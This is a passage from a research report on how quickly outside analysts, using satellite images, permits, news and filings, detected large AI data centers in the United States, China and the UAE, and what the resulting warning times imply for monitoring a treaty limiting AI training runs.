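At several of these campuses, outsiders could locate the site long before they could identify its user. At Fayetteville, the earliest known public statement naming Microsoft came a little over three years after QTS unveiled the campus. At Goodnight, Google's announcement came 15 months after Crusoe's filings. In July 2026, after that announcement, state filings still listed the owner as GN DC1 LLC, a Crusoe affiliate, and Epoch AI still marked Google's role as "speculative".

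That label seems reasonable, even though Google had announced the campus and confirmed its partnership with Crusoe to Cleanview. The company that announces a data center may not own the chips in it, and the chips' owner may not be the company that trains models on them. Epoch AI tracks the owner and the user separately, and often knows one better than the other. For example, it lists Microsoft as the owner of the chips at both Fairwater campuses, but OpenAI only as a "likely" user. The user is clearer at New Carlisle, which Amazon built for a single customer, Anthropic, according to OODA Loop's summary of a press feature.

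The intended user can also change during construction. At Abilene, Crusoe began clearing land for two more buildings on November 2, 2025. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* says that the original plan was for OpenAI and Oracle to use them, and that Nvidia and Meta reportedly took an interest before Microsoft acquired the site. Baxtel dates the end of the OpenAI and Oracle plan to March 2026. An analyst who named OpenAI as the future user when clearing began would have been wrong, even though that was the plan at the time.

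For a treaty between states, finding a data center would often be more urgent than identifying the company using it. The United States would have to answer for a campus in Texas regardless of which company rented it, and inspectors need an address more than a tenant's name. The company's identity matters more when it is the only evidence of what a building is for. QTS rents data centers to many kinds of customer, so its campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, could have held ordinary cloud servers. A monitor would have had reason to treat it as an AI site after learning that it was one of the identical AI data centers Microsoft was building around the country.

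A state might also find it easier to hide who uses a data center than to hide the site itself. It could declare a large data center, describe it as general cloud computing for its civil service, and let foreign analysts photograph it for years. Monitors could then expect something closer to the 38 months of notice at Fayetteville than to the 31-month delay only if they treated every very large data center as a possible AI site.

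### Sites nobody announced

The table of six campuses leaves out any that outsiders never found. It also can't show what share of large sites outsiders would have found if the companies had said nothing. All six projects were very large, and an owner or partner eventually announced at least five of them.

Guthrie's remark about identical data centers was unusual because it disclosed that unnamed sites existed. Outsiders therefore knew there were sites to find during the eight weeks between the remark and Microsoft's November announcement, and Epoch AI publicly named one of them in that time. But Guthrie said only that there were "several," so a detection rate can't be calculated.

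A better test would check, each time a company announces a campus from now on, whether and when outsiders had already published its location. Of these six, Fayetteville would pass, because outsiders identified it as an AI site eight days before the company's announcement. Goodnight would probably pass too, and Hyperion's result would depend on whether anyone reported the parish's plans between July and December 2024. A few dozen announcements would give a usable estimate for companies that eventually announce their campuses, but not for owners who never do.

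## Detection of sites built in months

Three recent American data centers were running chips less than eight months after work began. Two are xAI's Colossus sites in Memphis, and the third is a group of fabric tents that Meta filled with AI chips. The public learned of both Memphis sites within six weeks of the first visible work because the local chamber of commerce announced them.

The starting dates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, its page on Colossus 2, and SynMax.

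| Build | Work began | First public identification | First operation | Detection lag | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 24, 2024 | June 5, 2024 (announcement) | July 22, 2024 | 42 days | 47 days |
| Colossus 2 | February 28, 2025 | March 7, 2025 (announcement) | October 19, 2025 | 7 days | 226 days |
| Meta's tents | April 27, 2025 | | Probably by October 14, 2025 | | |

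The 42-day detection lag at Colossus 1 would be very good for an ordinary campus, but it covered nearly half of the 89 days between the first visible work and the first running chips.

### Colossus 1

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory in southwest Memphis. On September 2, 2024, Musk posted that xAI had brought 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips online that weekend. He wrote, "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days" (Fortune, 2024), but he didn't say what he counted as the start.

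xAI's count of 122 days, ending on September 2, puts the start of the build at May 3. Epoch AI dates the first visible work, a new road on the site, to April 24, which would make the build 131 days long. xAI may have started its count after work on the road began.

The 122 days could have ended on July 22, when Musk announced the start of training, which would mean work began on March 22. Lockwood cites Nvidia for the 122-day figure and for the claim that 19 days passed between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training. xAI's *Why we chose Memphis* says the company arrived in the city in March 2024. With a March 22 start, the detection lag would be 75 days instead of 42. Early May is the more likely start, since Musk's post ties the count to the September weekend, but crews could have worked inside the factory for weeks before anything changed outside.

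The public first heard of the project on June 5. Greater Memphis Chamber's *VELOCITY MEETS POTENCY* (2024) announced that xAI would build the world's largest supercomputer in "a former manufacturing facility" and thanked the building's owner, Phoenix Investors. Hardiman's *Elon Musk-founded xAI to build ‘gigafactory of compute’ in Memphis* (2024) was online at 11:29 that morning. According to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024), an NPR story, the chamber's chief executive refused to give the location at the press conference, citing "global security concerns".

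The address stayed secret only briefly after the press conference. ABC24's *'True,' says Elon Musk* (2024) pointed out that Phoenix owned only a handful of properties in Memphis, one of which was the old Electrolux plant. This was good reporting, but it started from the chamber's announcement, so it doesn't count as an independent detection.

The announcement also understated the project's progress. It described the project as awaiting approval from the regional power authority and other public bodies, but going by Epoch AI's start date, work had already been under way for six weeks. Members of the city council told NPR that they had learned of the project on the day of the announcement or the night before. The mayor, the chamber and the utilities already knew, and the local utility's officials had signed nondisclosure agreements.

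On July 9, 34 days after the announcement, the utility published its map of the site's substations. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the map showed an existing 8-megawatt substation and a future 150-megawatt one. The map confirmed the location and planned scale but was a poor guide to when the site would start. Epoch AI estimates that 100,000 of these chips need 139 megawatts, so 8 megawatts could run fewer than 6,000. An analyst who relied on the map would have expected little computing until the new substation was ready.

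Musk announced 13 days later that training had begun. Data Center Dynamics said it was unclear how much of the cluster was online. Datatechvibe's *xAI’s Memphis Supercluster is Live, with up to 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs* gives SemiAnalysis's estimate of about 32,000 chips, which would need roughly 45 megawatts before cooling. Either many of those chips were idle or most of the power came from the gas generators that had begun arriving in June.

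July 22 counts as the date of first operation if a few thousand running chips are enough. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 25,000 H100-equivalents by August 11 and the full 100,000 on September 2. The warning time was 89 days if measured to the full cluster. If Nvidia's 19-day period ended on July 22, the first rack arrived around July 3. Inspectors visiting on the day of the announcement would probably have found a factory under conversion with no AI racks.

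xAI's count for the next phase is harder to match with outside evidence. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* repeats the company's claim that it doubled the cluster to about 200,000 chips in roughly 92 more days. Epoch AI dates that milestone to February 17, 2025, which is 168 days after September 2. The company may have been counting to the day it installed the chips instead of the day they were all running.

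### Colossus 2

Outsiders knew that xAI was planning something much larger before they knew where. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Memphis Announces Expansion Of Supercomputer with Addition Of Tech Companies* (2024), published on December 4, said that Colossus would grow to more than a million chips and presented this as an expansion of the existing facility. Hardiman's *Colossus* reports that xAI had been interested in a warehouse on Tulane Road for months before contractors began felling the pines beside it in late February 2025. The public didn't yet know what the warehouse was for.

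The public learned of the site on March 7, a week after the date Epoch AI gives for the first clearing. At noon that day, the television station WREG reported the chamber's announcement and said it had found property records showing that CTC Properties, an xAI affiliate, had bought several parcels that day for almost $80 million (Surrett and Hardiman, 2025, *XAI building new data center in Whitehaven*). The contractors had therefore started clearing before the sale went through, and someone who watched only property records would have missed the first week of work.

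The announcement and the sale came on the same day, so it's hard to know how long reporters would have needed without the chamber's help. Anyone who knew that CTC belonged to xAI could have linked the sale to xAI from the records alone. On July 18, The Daily Memphian's *Elon Musk’s xAI buys former power plant in Southaven* (2025) used county records to report that xAI had bought an old power plant just across the Mississippi border. Even if outsiders had noticed the warehouse only then, they would have had 93 days before the first chips ran.

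The date of first operation is less certain. In an image from September 8, Epoch AI saw 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, but the gas turbines in Mississippi were not fully connected. By October 19 they appeared to be. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports an earlier date, citing SemiAnalysis's claim that 200 megawatts was running six months after the purchase. If chips were running by September 16, when SemiAnalysis published its article, the warning time falls from 226 days to at most 193. SemiAnalysis may have meant cooling capacity, which would match the chillers Epoch AI saw.

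The builder's own count is much shorter. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an investor prospectus filed after the company bought xAI in February 2026, says the first cluster at Colossus 2 came online in 91 days, "even faster" than the 122 days at Colossus 1, but doesn't give a starting date. If the 91 days began with the first clearing, they ended on May 30, more than three months before the image with the unconnected turbines. If they ended on October 19, they began on July 20, almost five months after contractors cleared the trees.

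The two company figures therefore probably start at different stages of work. By Epoch AI's dates, Colossus 1 took 131 days to reach its first 100,000 chips. Colossus 2 took longer, 233 days, to reach its first cluster, which had nearly three times the computing capacity.

Outsiders found Colossus 2 quickly but were too optimistic about how fast it would grow. In the autumn of 2025, SemiAnalysis thought the site could reach a gigawatt about three months after its first 200 megawatts, according to Bisnow. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's IT power was still 239 megawatts in mid-January 2026, then rose to 490 megawatts in April and 946 in June.

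SpaceX's figures are also higher than Epoch AI's. According to the prospectus, the two Memphis sites together had 1.0 gigawatt of computing power on March 31, 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for early April are 340 megawatts at Colossus 1 and 490 at Colossus 2, a total of 830, about a sixth less. Part of the gap may come from how the two measure computing power. SpaceX multiplies the number of installed chips by the power each one draws, so it includes chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI relies partly on visible cooling equipment, so its total would leave out chips that xAI could not yet cool.

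Analysts can't measure the detection lag for Colossus 2 from the date of its grid connection, because the site had no utility power as of May 2026. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that all its electricity came from gas turbines at the Southaven power plant. The Memphis utility had given a clue to the site's size in May 2025, when it disclosed that it was studying grid connections of between 260 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts for the site, though xAI had not made a final request.

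### Meta's tents

Meta's tents are industrial fabric structures with climate control. According to SynMax, Meta put AI chips and prefabricated power and cooling modules inside them while the concrete walls of the permanent buildings were still curing. SynMax calls this the fastest of the 138 projects it reviewed, but does not say when the chips came online. It also says that Meta began installing the chips in the spring of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the date it gives for the first structures, June 22.

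SynMax doesn't name the site either, and its review includes 11 Meta projects. The best match is Prometheus, Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio. Epoch AI puts Prometheus at zero computing capacity on September 20, 2025, and at about 92,000 H100-equivalents on October 14. If the match is right, the build took 146 to 170 days from clearing to first operation. Epoch AI's figure covers the whole campus, so some of that capacity may have been in ordinary buildings.

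The detection lag is unknown because no dated source shows whether Meta or an outsider first described the tents in public. An analyst who recognized the first structures in satellite images on June 22 would have done so 56 days after clearing began and 90 to 114 days before the chips ran. This would have been difficult, since a large tent on a building site looks more like storage than a data center.

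Analysts who detected Prometheus late would also have missed a lot of growth. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 410,000 H100-equivalents by January 18, 2026, more than four times its capacity 96 days earlier.

SynMax found that Meta's projects took longer overall than the industry average, despite its use of tents. It also considers the tents riskier to operate, though a government in a hurry might accept that risk.

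### Turbines that xAI did not declare

The chamber announced both Memphis sites, so neither shows how quickly outsiders can find what a builder doesn't disclose. The gas turbines are a better test because xAI did not volunteer how many it was using, although they stood at known addresses.

Turbine generators began to appear at Colossus 1 in June 2024. NPR counted at least 18 in a story of September 11, carried by Michigan Public, so the first were there for at most about three months before a public count. Aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center on March 31, 2025, 201 days later, showed 35. If NPR's count was complete, 17 more had arrived in between. These would have been there for about 100 days on average before they were photographed if they arrived at a steady rate, and for up to 201 days if they all came just after NPR's count. The photographs became public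 in April, which added a short further delay.

The permit for 15 turbines is a less reliable benchmark than it seems, because it's possible that none of the 35 turbines had a permit on the day of the flight. The Federation of American Scientists says xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. But the county health department and the federal Environmental Protection Agency told NPR in September 2024 that the turbines had no air permits, and xAI dates its county permit for 15 turbines to July 2025.

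Estimating the site's electricity use would not have exposed the extra turbines. In May 2025, the site got 150 megawatts from the grid. Epoch AI estimated that the chips needed 278 megawatts, or 334 to 417 with cooling and other overheads. On-site generation therefore had to supply 184 to 267 megawatts. Fifteen turbines of the 16.5-megawatt type that Cleanview lists for the site could produce 248, enough for most of that range. An analyst who did this calculation could reasonably have concluded that 15 turbines were enough and the company had no reason to install 35.

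The former power plant in Southaven, which supplies Colossus 2, was harder to observe from the ground. Black privacy fabric on the fence and a thin line of trees hide most of the plant from the road, according to Scientific American. The table uses Cleanview's figures to show how the number of turbines changed.

| Date | Turbines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | Temporary turbines on xAI's arrival |
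| Late 2025 | 27 | Cleanview's timeline |
| April 2026 | 33 | Belief of the groups suing xAI |
| After the April lawsuit | 46 | Mississippi's environmental regulator |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | Cleanview's count from satellite images |

xAI did not necessarily install 26 turbines in the weeks between the last three figures. The regulator counted only temporary, mobile turbines, while Cleanview's 59 also include what it calls semi-permanent installations, so some of the 13 turbines separating those two counts could have been standing for months.

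Cleanview's timeline shows that 19 temporary turbines arrived between March and May 2026, which accounts for the rise from 27 to 46. Even if the first came on March 1, it had been there for 73 days when a satellite photographed the plant on May 13. If the turbines arrived at a steady rate, the average would be about five weeks. The regulator's count came earlier, so the actual delay was probably shorter. These turbines were counted sooner after arrival than those at Colossus 1, presumably because several groups were by then watching xAI closely and had a lawsuit to support.

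Even a few weeks' delay can leave a lot of computing capacity undetected. The 59 turbines had a combined capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts, an average of 22 megawatts each. Thirteen turbines of that size would supply about 286 megawatts, enough for 191 to 238 megawatts of IT power. The upper figure is about what the whole first cluster at Colossus 2 used.

Permits were little help in either state. Memphis's county regulated turbines only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days, and Mississippi exempted mobile ones for up to a year. In March 2026, Mississippi approved 41 permanent generators for Southaven, totaling about 1.2 gigawatts, but xAI had not installed any of them by mid-May. The permit gave a fair idea of the plant's eventual scale but described entirely different machines from those running. The Southern Environmental Law Center disputes the exemption, arguing that federal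 law treats the mobile units as stationary.

### How the builders saved time

Builders told Musk that a data center would take 18 to 24 months, according to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer*. SpaceX's prospectus gives a benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site on open land. Musk decided that xAI couldn't wait for a new building, so he looked for a vacant factory in good condition.

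The Electrolux plant already had 785,000 square feet of air-conditioned space, a cooling tower and heavy electrical feeds. xAI still had to install far more power and cooling, but crews could work inside the building from the start. The warehouse at Colossus 2 was larger, at about a million square feet, and dated from 2023.

Standard equipment shortened the next stage. Data Center Frontier explains that xAI treats the liquid-cooled rack as its basic unit. The company can install the same racks in almost any large building without redesigning the hall each time. Meta similarly uses power and cooling equipment that arrives in finished modules, and it replaces the building with tents, which are quicker to put up.

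Power was the hardest part to speed up. xAI avoided waiting for the grid by using trailer-mounted turbines and large batteries. This was expensive and led to lawsuits, and in May 2026 the company admitted that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the Southaven turbines.

The table shows which of the usual visible stages remained.

| Visible stage | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Meta's tents |
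|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | A new road | Trees beside the warehouse | Yes |
| Foundations, frame and roof | Already there | Already there | Fabric structures, 56 days after clearing |
| Cooling equipment | Added to the existing tower | 121 chillers in place by September 8, 2025 | Prefabricated modules |
| On-site power | Generators from June 2024 | Turbines across the state border | Prefabricated modules |

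Analysts normally have months to notice a site while its shell is being built, but a conversion skips that stage. The equipment that distinguishes a data center from a warehouse still arrives late. At Colossus 2, the September image with the chillers came 41 days before the first chips appeared to be running, compared with 90 days at Stargate Abilene. An earlier image might have shown some of the chillers, but an analyst would have needed a reason to order it. The turbines were in another state, so an image of the warehouse alone would not have shown them.

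Conversions can also avoid much of the paperwork that reveals American campuses early. xAI says that the Electrolux site was already zoned for its use, so it needed no rezoning hearing. It told the mayor that it would pay full property taxes, which meant no public vote on a tax break was needed. It leased the building, so there was no deed of sale. Because the turbines were also outside the county's permit rules, the project was unlikely to appear in public records before the chamber announced it.

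There were deeds for Colossus 2 and for a third building, a former warehouse in Southaven. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025) says that the news site The Information reported the warehouse purchase on December 30, 2025, citing property records and a person familiar with the matter. Musk posted about the purchase the same day. The reporters had their own evidence, so this appears to be the only xAI data center building that outsiders identified independently. Data Center Frontier reports that the building was due to start operating in February 2026. If xAI met that date, the warning time was 33 to 60 days.

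## Detection of sites in China and the Gulf

Public permit files and independent local news outlets reveal many American campuses early, but both are scarcer in China and the Gulf. News of large sites there has still come out quickly because governments and builders publicized the projects themselves. The median lag from first visible work to first public mention is at most three days for the five sites in the table, compared with at most eight months for the American campuses built on open land.

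Independent analysis came much later. Epoch AI's database included only American sites when it launched on November 4, 2025, and all three Chinese sites in the table appear to have been running by then.

The construction and operating dates come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, *Alibaba Zhangbei* and *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, except for the date of the first work at Ajman, which comes from the Federation of American Scientists. The last column shows the time from the start of work to the site's entry in the database. It is a range from the database's launch, the earliest a site could have been entered, to a date by which the site was certainly listed.

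| Site | Work began | First public mention | Detection lag | First operation | Warning time | Months until database entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, China | October 8, 2023 | October 11, 2023 (state media, after a ceremony) | 3 days | June 11, 2025 | 20 months | 25–37 |
| VNET Ulanqab, China | Late March 2024 | March 25, 2024 (announcement) | About 0 | July 1, 2025 | 15 months | 19–31 |
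| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | May 1, 2024 | By March 24, 2025 (foreign trade press) | At most 11 months | September 17, 2025 | At least 6 months | 18–26 |
| Ajman, UAE | By May 3, 2024 | October 15, 2024 (announcement) | At least 5 months | Due December 2026 | About 26 months | |
| Stargate UAE | June 9, 2025 | May 22, 2025 (announcement) | −18 days | Estimated December 1, 2026 | 18 months | 5–17 |

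The three Chinese sites took 15 to 20 months from first work to first operation, similar to Stargate Abilene's 16. The Ulanqab figure may be slightly low because Epoch AI assumed three months of fit-out after the building was structurally complete in April 2025, rather than its usual 150 days. Using 150 days would move first operation to about September and add roughly two months of warning.

### Horinger

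The groundbreaking ceremony for Huawei's campus in Horinger, a development zone in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, took place on October 8, 2023. Epoch AI dates the first clearing in all three zones of the site to the same day. Three days later, *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023), an English-language article in the state-owned China Daily, gave the owner, location, area (398 hectares) and planned capacity of more than a million servers. Its illustration came from a Hohhot news site, so local coverage in Chinese probably appeared within the same three days, if not earlier.

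It is harder to say when anyone abroad first noticed Horinger. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, shows that the group lowered its estimate of the site's computing capacity on November 6, 2026, so the database already included the site. Epoch AI published its detailed report on Horinger the same day. A foreign newspaper or research firm may well have written about the campus earlier, but no dated example has been found.

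| Step | Date | Days after clearing began | Days before first operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report in Chinese | Probably by October 11, 2023 | At most 3 | At least 609 |
| Report in English, in Chinese state media | October 11, 2023 | 3 | 609 |
| Earliest known foreign listing (Epoch AI's database) | Between November 4, 2025 and November 6, 2026 | 758 to 1,125 | −146 to −513 |
| Epoch AI's detailed report | November 6, 2026 | 1,125 | −513 |

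The October 2023 article described a cloud data center and mentioned AI only as one of several industries that would benefit, so on a strict reading it identified a large data center but not an AI campus. If Epoch AI's entry was the first public statement to connect the site with AI, the detection lag was 25 to 37 months and the warning time was negative, as at Fayetteville, Georgia. Even so, a treaty monitor who read that Huawei was planning a million servers on 398 hectares would probably have put the site on a watch list.

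An analyst who kept watching the site could in time have judged whether it was meant for AI work. Two of the three zones now have enough cooling equipment to suggest that it is, and the third does not. An image from February 24, 2025 shows the first building structurally complete, 107 days before Epoch AI thinks it started running. Epoch AI estimated the starting date without any statement from Huawei, relying partly on colored smears over the cooling fans. These smears appear when the blades are turning, because a satellite records each color at a slightly different moment.

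### Ceremonies, planning approvals and tenders

Ceremonies are a useful source because Chinese local governments want credit for attracting investment. VNET, a data center company, announced its signing ceremony with the city of Ulanqab in the same month that clearing began there. In 2026, Inner Mongolia signed 12 computing projects worth 186.46 billion yuan (about $27 billion) on one Saturday, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*, which drew on the state news agency Xinhua. A signing is weaker evidence than a groundbreaking, though, because the investor may never build. Visits by senior officials can also be informative. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) notes that coverage of the vice premier's tour in May 2026 contained new details about the region's plans.

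Planning documents are more precise. China Daily's *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot* (November 2024) described a design that Horinger's planning committee had just approved for Volcano Engine, the cloud business of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The first phase would have four data center buildings, a 110-kilovolt substation, two underground water tanks and 100 megawatts of rack capacity. The description named the company and gave more detail than many American zoning notices do.

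Some cities publish lists of future sites. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) released a list of proposed data centers that met its building guidelines, with the applicant, address, number of racks and design power for each. The first several entries each have 3,000 racks and a design power of 18 megawatts. These sites are far too small for Epoch AI's database, but a state that wanted to split its computing among many ordinary buildings might choose sites of about this size.

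Tenders can reveal who is buying data center services and from whom. For example, Shanghai Huangpu District Data Bureau's *政务云互联网数据中心租用*, a contract for renting data center space for the district's government cloud, lists the names and addresses of the buyer and the seller (China Mobile's Shanghai subsidiary) and the price, 2.8 million yuan. The district awarded the contract by open tender under the national procurement law. Private companies buying for themselves generally don't have to hold such tenders, which limits how much tenders can reveal about a campus like Alibaba's. None of the five sites in the table is known to have been discovered through a tender.

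Stock exchange filings can reveal a large computing contract without naming the customer. In July 2026, Hec Technology, a listed supplier of electronics and materials, disclosed a computing contract worth up to 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion), its third above 10 billion yuan in two months. According to Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Jumps After Landing Another Computing Services Deal* (2026), the unit that will buy and install the servers was set up only in April, and the customer is a new corporate client that the company did not name. An analyst could infer that a large installation of AI servers was coming, but would still have to find the site.

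Epoch AI's work on Horinger is the best-documented case of analysts combining official Chinese paperwork with satellite images. A local government notice reported that the campus's second building had completed its acceptance filing around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI had seen little construction activity there in August and took the notice as confirmation that the structure was finished. It allowed three more months for installing servers and estimated a start date of December 22. Analysts had already found the campus, and the notice gave them about three months' warning of the second building's expected start.

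### Zhangbei

Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei County, northwest of Beijing, is difficult to date because the company already had a data center there. *Mapping China's inland data centers*, by sinocities, reports that Alibaba opened a large facility in the county in 2016. The article seems to be from the autumn of 2024, since it describes Microsoft's plan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as recent news. By then, the groundwork that Epoch AI dates to May 1, 2024 had been visible for several months. Anyone who looked up Alibaba and Zhangbei at that time would have found the 2016 facility.

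The earliest dated foreign description of Zhangbei as an AI site is *Top five AI data centers in China* (Tomás, 2025), which the trade publication RCR Wireless published on March 24, 2025. If the article refers to the new construction, the detection lag was at most 327 days and outsiders had at least 177 days' warning. But it may well refer to the older facility. The Federation of American Scientists illustrates its report with an image labeled as Alibaba's Zhangbei data center, which stands about 3 kilometers from the coordinates that Epoch AI uses. Those coordinates come from a copy of Epoch AI's database that the data visualization group Globaia (2026) made in September 2026.

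The start date is also uncertain. In Globaia's copy, the first dated event at Zhangbei is the installation of new chillers on July 23, 2024, almost three months after the start date on Epoch AI's page. Counting from July would reduce the lag to at most eight months. Epoch AI describes part of the work as upgrading buildings with new chillers, so Zhangbei may be partly a conversion. That would make it harder to spot than Horinger, because adding cooling equipment to a known data center disturbs much less land than clearing 398 hectares.

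Epoch AI used snow to work out which buildings were running. In an image from December 23, 2025, snow had settled in the fan openings of some chillers but not others. Warm air from a working chiller would have melted the snow, so Epoch AI concluded that the chillers with snow in them were off.

### Ajman and Stargate UAE

The Federation of American Scientists found fenced yards at Ajman in the image from May 3, 2024. Khazna announced the data center on October 15, 165 days after that image. If the yards belonged to the project, the lag from construction start was at least 165 days, one of the longest in the table.

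However, nobody is known to have identified the site from that image at the time. A housing development was going up just to the east and a power company's facility stood to the northwest, so an analyst in May 2024 could reasonably have thought the yards belonged to either. Khazna's claim in October that it had already broken ground was accurate.

Khazna's later claims were less reliable. On April 21, 2025, the company reported that the steel structures were complete, though the foundations had been unfinished 18 days earlier and the steel was still incomplete in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the Federation of American Scientists thinks the statement was optimistic or timed to make the project look further along. The latest image in its study is from November 13, 2025, so it publicly corrected the claim at least 206 days after Khazna made it,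 even though suitable images already existed.

Khazna also delayed the opening, first promising operation by the third quarter of 2025 and then moving completion of the initial phase to December 2026. Under the first schedule, the announcement would have given 9 to 12 months' warning. If the building opens this month, it will have given about 26 months.

Analysts did not have to detect Stargate UAE, a much larger project in Abu Dhabi. The state-backed Emirati company G42 and its partners, including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, announced the one-gigawatt data center on May 22, 2025, 18 days before clearing began. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) put the surrounding campus at 26 square kilometers and said the first phase would open in 2026, probably with 100,000 Nvidia chips.

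Information about the construction of Stargate UAE has come mainly from the builder. In The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), G42 described the work as well under way and on course for 2026. The next day, Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) repeated the schedule and included a photograph from the Emirati state news agency. Epoch AI bought one high-resolution image, taken on November 16, 2025, which showed two partly built buildings. As of November 18, 2026, it had no newer one.

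Epoch AI's estimate that both buildings would be running by December 1, 2026 therefore rests on a year-old image and a comparison with Ajman. In that image, the Stargate buildings looked three to six months behind Ajman's but were going up faster. A delay of several months or an early start could easily have gone unnoticed.

The Gulf builders also had a particular reason to be open about their projects. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to the UAE because of the country's ties to China, and the project was part of a deal that President Trump brokered. Export agreements reportedly allow purchases of about 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A builder that needs U.S. permission to buy chips can hardly hide the data center from the U.S. government, so these two sites provide little evidence of how long a secret data center would go undetected.

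### Language, attention and secrecy

The language barrier explains almost none of the delay before Horinger entered Epoch AI's database. English speakers could read the owner's name and the site's location and size three days after the ceremony, at least 755 days before Epoch AI added the site.

The language barrier may matter more for documents that nobody publishes in English. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) gives an example from national policy. On June 9, 2026, Bloomberg reported a five-year, 2-trillion-yuan plan for data centers, citing unnamed sources. Chinese officials had given the same total at a press conference in January 2025, about 17 months earlier. Trivium sells analysis of Chinese policy, so it has an interest in showing what others miss, but the dates are specific. Bloomberg also reported a requirement for at least 80% domestic chips,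 which the January 2025 total did not cover.

Machine translation has made Chinese documents much easier to read, so finding them is now the larger problem. Some Chinese government websites don't open from abroad. Western mapping services show misaligned streets and blurred patches around data centers near Zhangbei, while Chinese services place buildings more accurately but often have little information about them.

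The delay was mostly due to analysts' priorities. Epoch AI began with the United States and ranks sites mainly by computing capacity. When Horinger's first building started running, it had about 19,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Colossus 1 had nine months earlier. It was also easy to overlook because Hohhot started construction on 30 big data projects in 2023, according to China Daily's *Hohhot city strives to be China's Cloud Valley* (2023), and the early reports gave foreign readers little reason to single out Huawei's.

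In early September 2026, only three of the 86 sites in the database were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of what anyone can verify from open sources. That is probably part of the reason, but by November 6 the database covered at least five Chinese campuses. Satellites had been photographing Horinger for three years by then. The quick increase suggests the evidence was available but few people had been working on it.

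Secrecy has had more effect on what analysts know about the inside of these buildings. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips at Ulanqab but marks both as speculative, and until October 30, 2026 it listed VNET as the owner. According to its change log, in November 2026 it cut its estimate of current computing capacity at another Huawei campus, in Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its power estimate barely changed. Epoch AI had revised its view of which chips were inside, and more satellite images would not necessarily have prevented the error. At Horinger, it has to assume that Huawei fills its racks at the average rate for the whole development zone, about 76%.

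Analysts could correctly identify the location and electricity use of a Chinese campus but still misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of nearly two. This would be an early problem for an agreement that limited the number of chips at each site.

### Sites that builders tried to hide

In none of the five cases did outsiders find a data center that its builder had tried to conceal. Officials publicized Horinger and Ulanqab, and Khazna's statements exaggerated its progress. In October 2024, journalists and students from Mongolia, Bangladesh, Kazakhstan and elsewhere toured Huawei's data center in Ulanqab on a visit organized partly by the regional internet regulator, according to China Daily's *Ulaanqab Huawei Cloud Data Center leads green data development* (2024). A government breaking a treaty would cancel such tours and ceremonies, and without that publicity analysts would not match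 the three-day lag at Horinger.

The closest case is a data center that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek is reportedly building in Ulanqab. In the summer of 2026, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the project in describing a site of roughly one gigawatt. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, DeepSeek had not confirmed the plan. On September 7, TechNode (2026) relayed another Bloomberg report that the company wanted at least 160,000 Huawei chips there to run its models for users rather than train new ones.

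This looks like an independent detection. The published accounts relied on people who talked to reporters, not on satellite images or official documents. The detection lag can't be calculated without a construction start date. The site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, which would give more than a year of warning. DeepSeek's silence could be ordinary commercial caution, though, and a one-gigawatt campus in a city full of data centers would be hard to hide for long.

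## How soon a treaty would need to know

Monitors need to find a secret AI campus early enough for other governments to stop its owner from completing a forbidden job. The deadline depends on how fast the chips could finish that job once they were running, and on how long the other governments would need to confirm the violation and end it. The first can be calculated, and past treaties give a rough idea of the second.

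### How long a forbidden training run would take

AI developers describe the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Dividing that total by the speed of the hardware gives the time:

training time = total operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a developer achieves only a share of their top speed, called utilization. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ (a quadrillion) operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. They would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days and a run of 10²⁴ in about 7 hours.

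The smaller run matters because a detailed draft treaty would ban anything larger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set the limit at 10²⁴ operations in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt development of AI far more capable than humans. The limit is about a third of the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues considered near the state of the art in August 2025. The larger run is well within the industry's reach. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

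The table applies the formula to the smallest clusters that matter under the draft and to three sites described earlier, again at 40% utilization.

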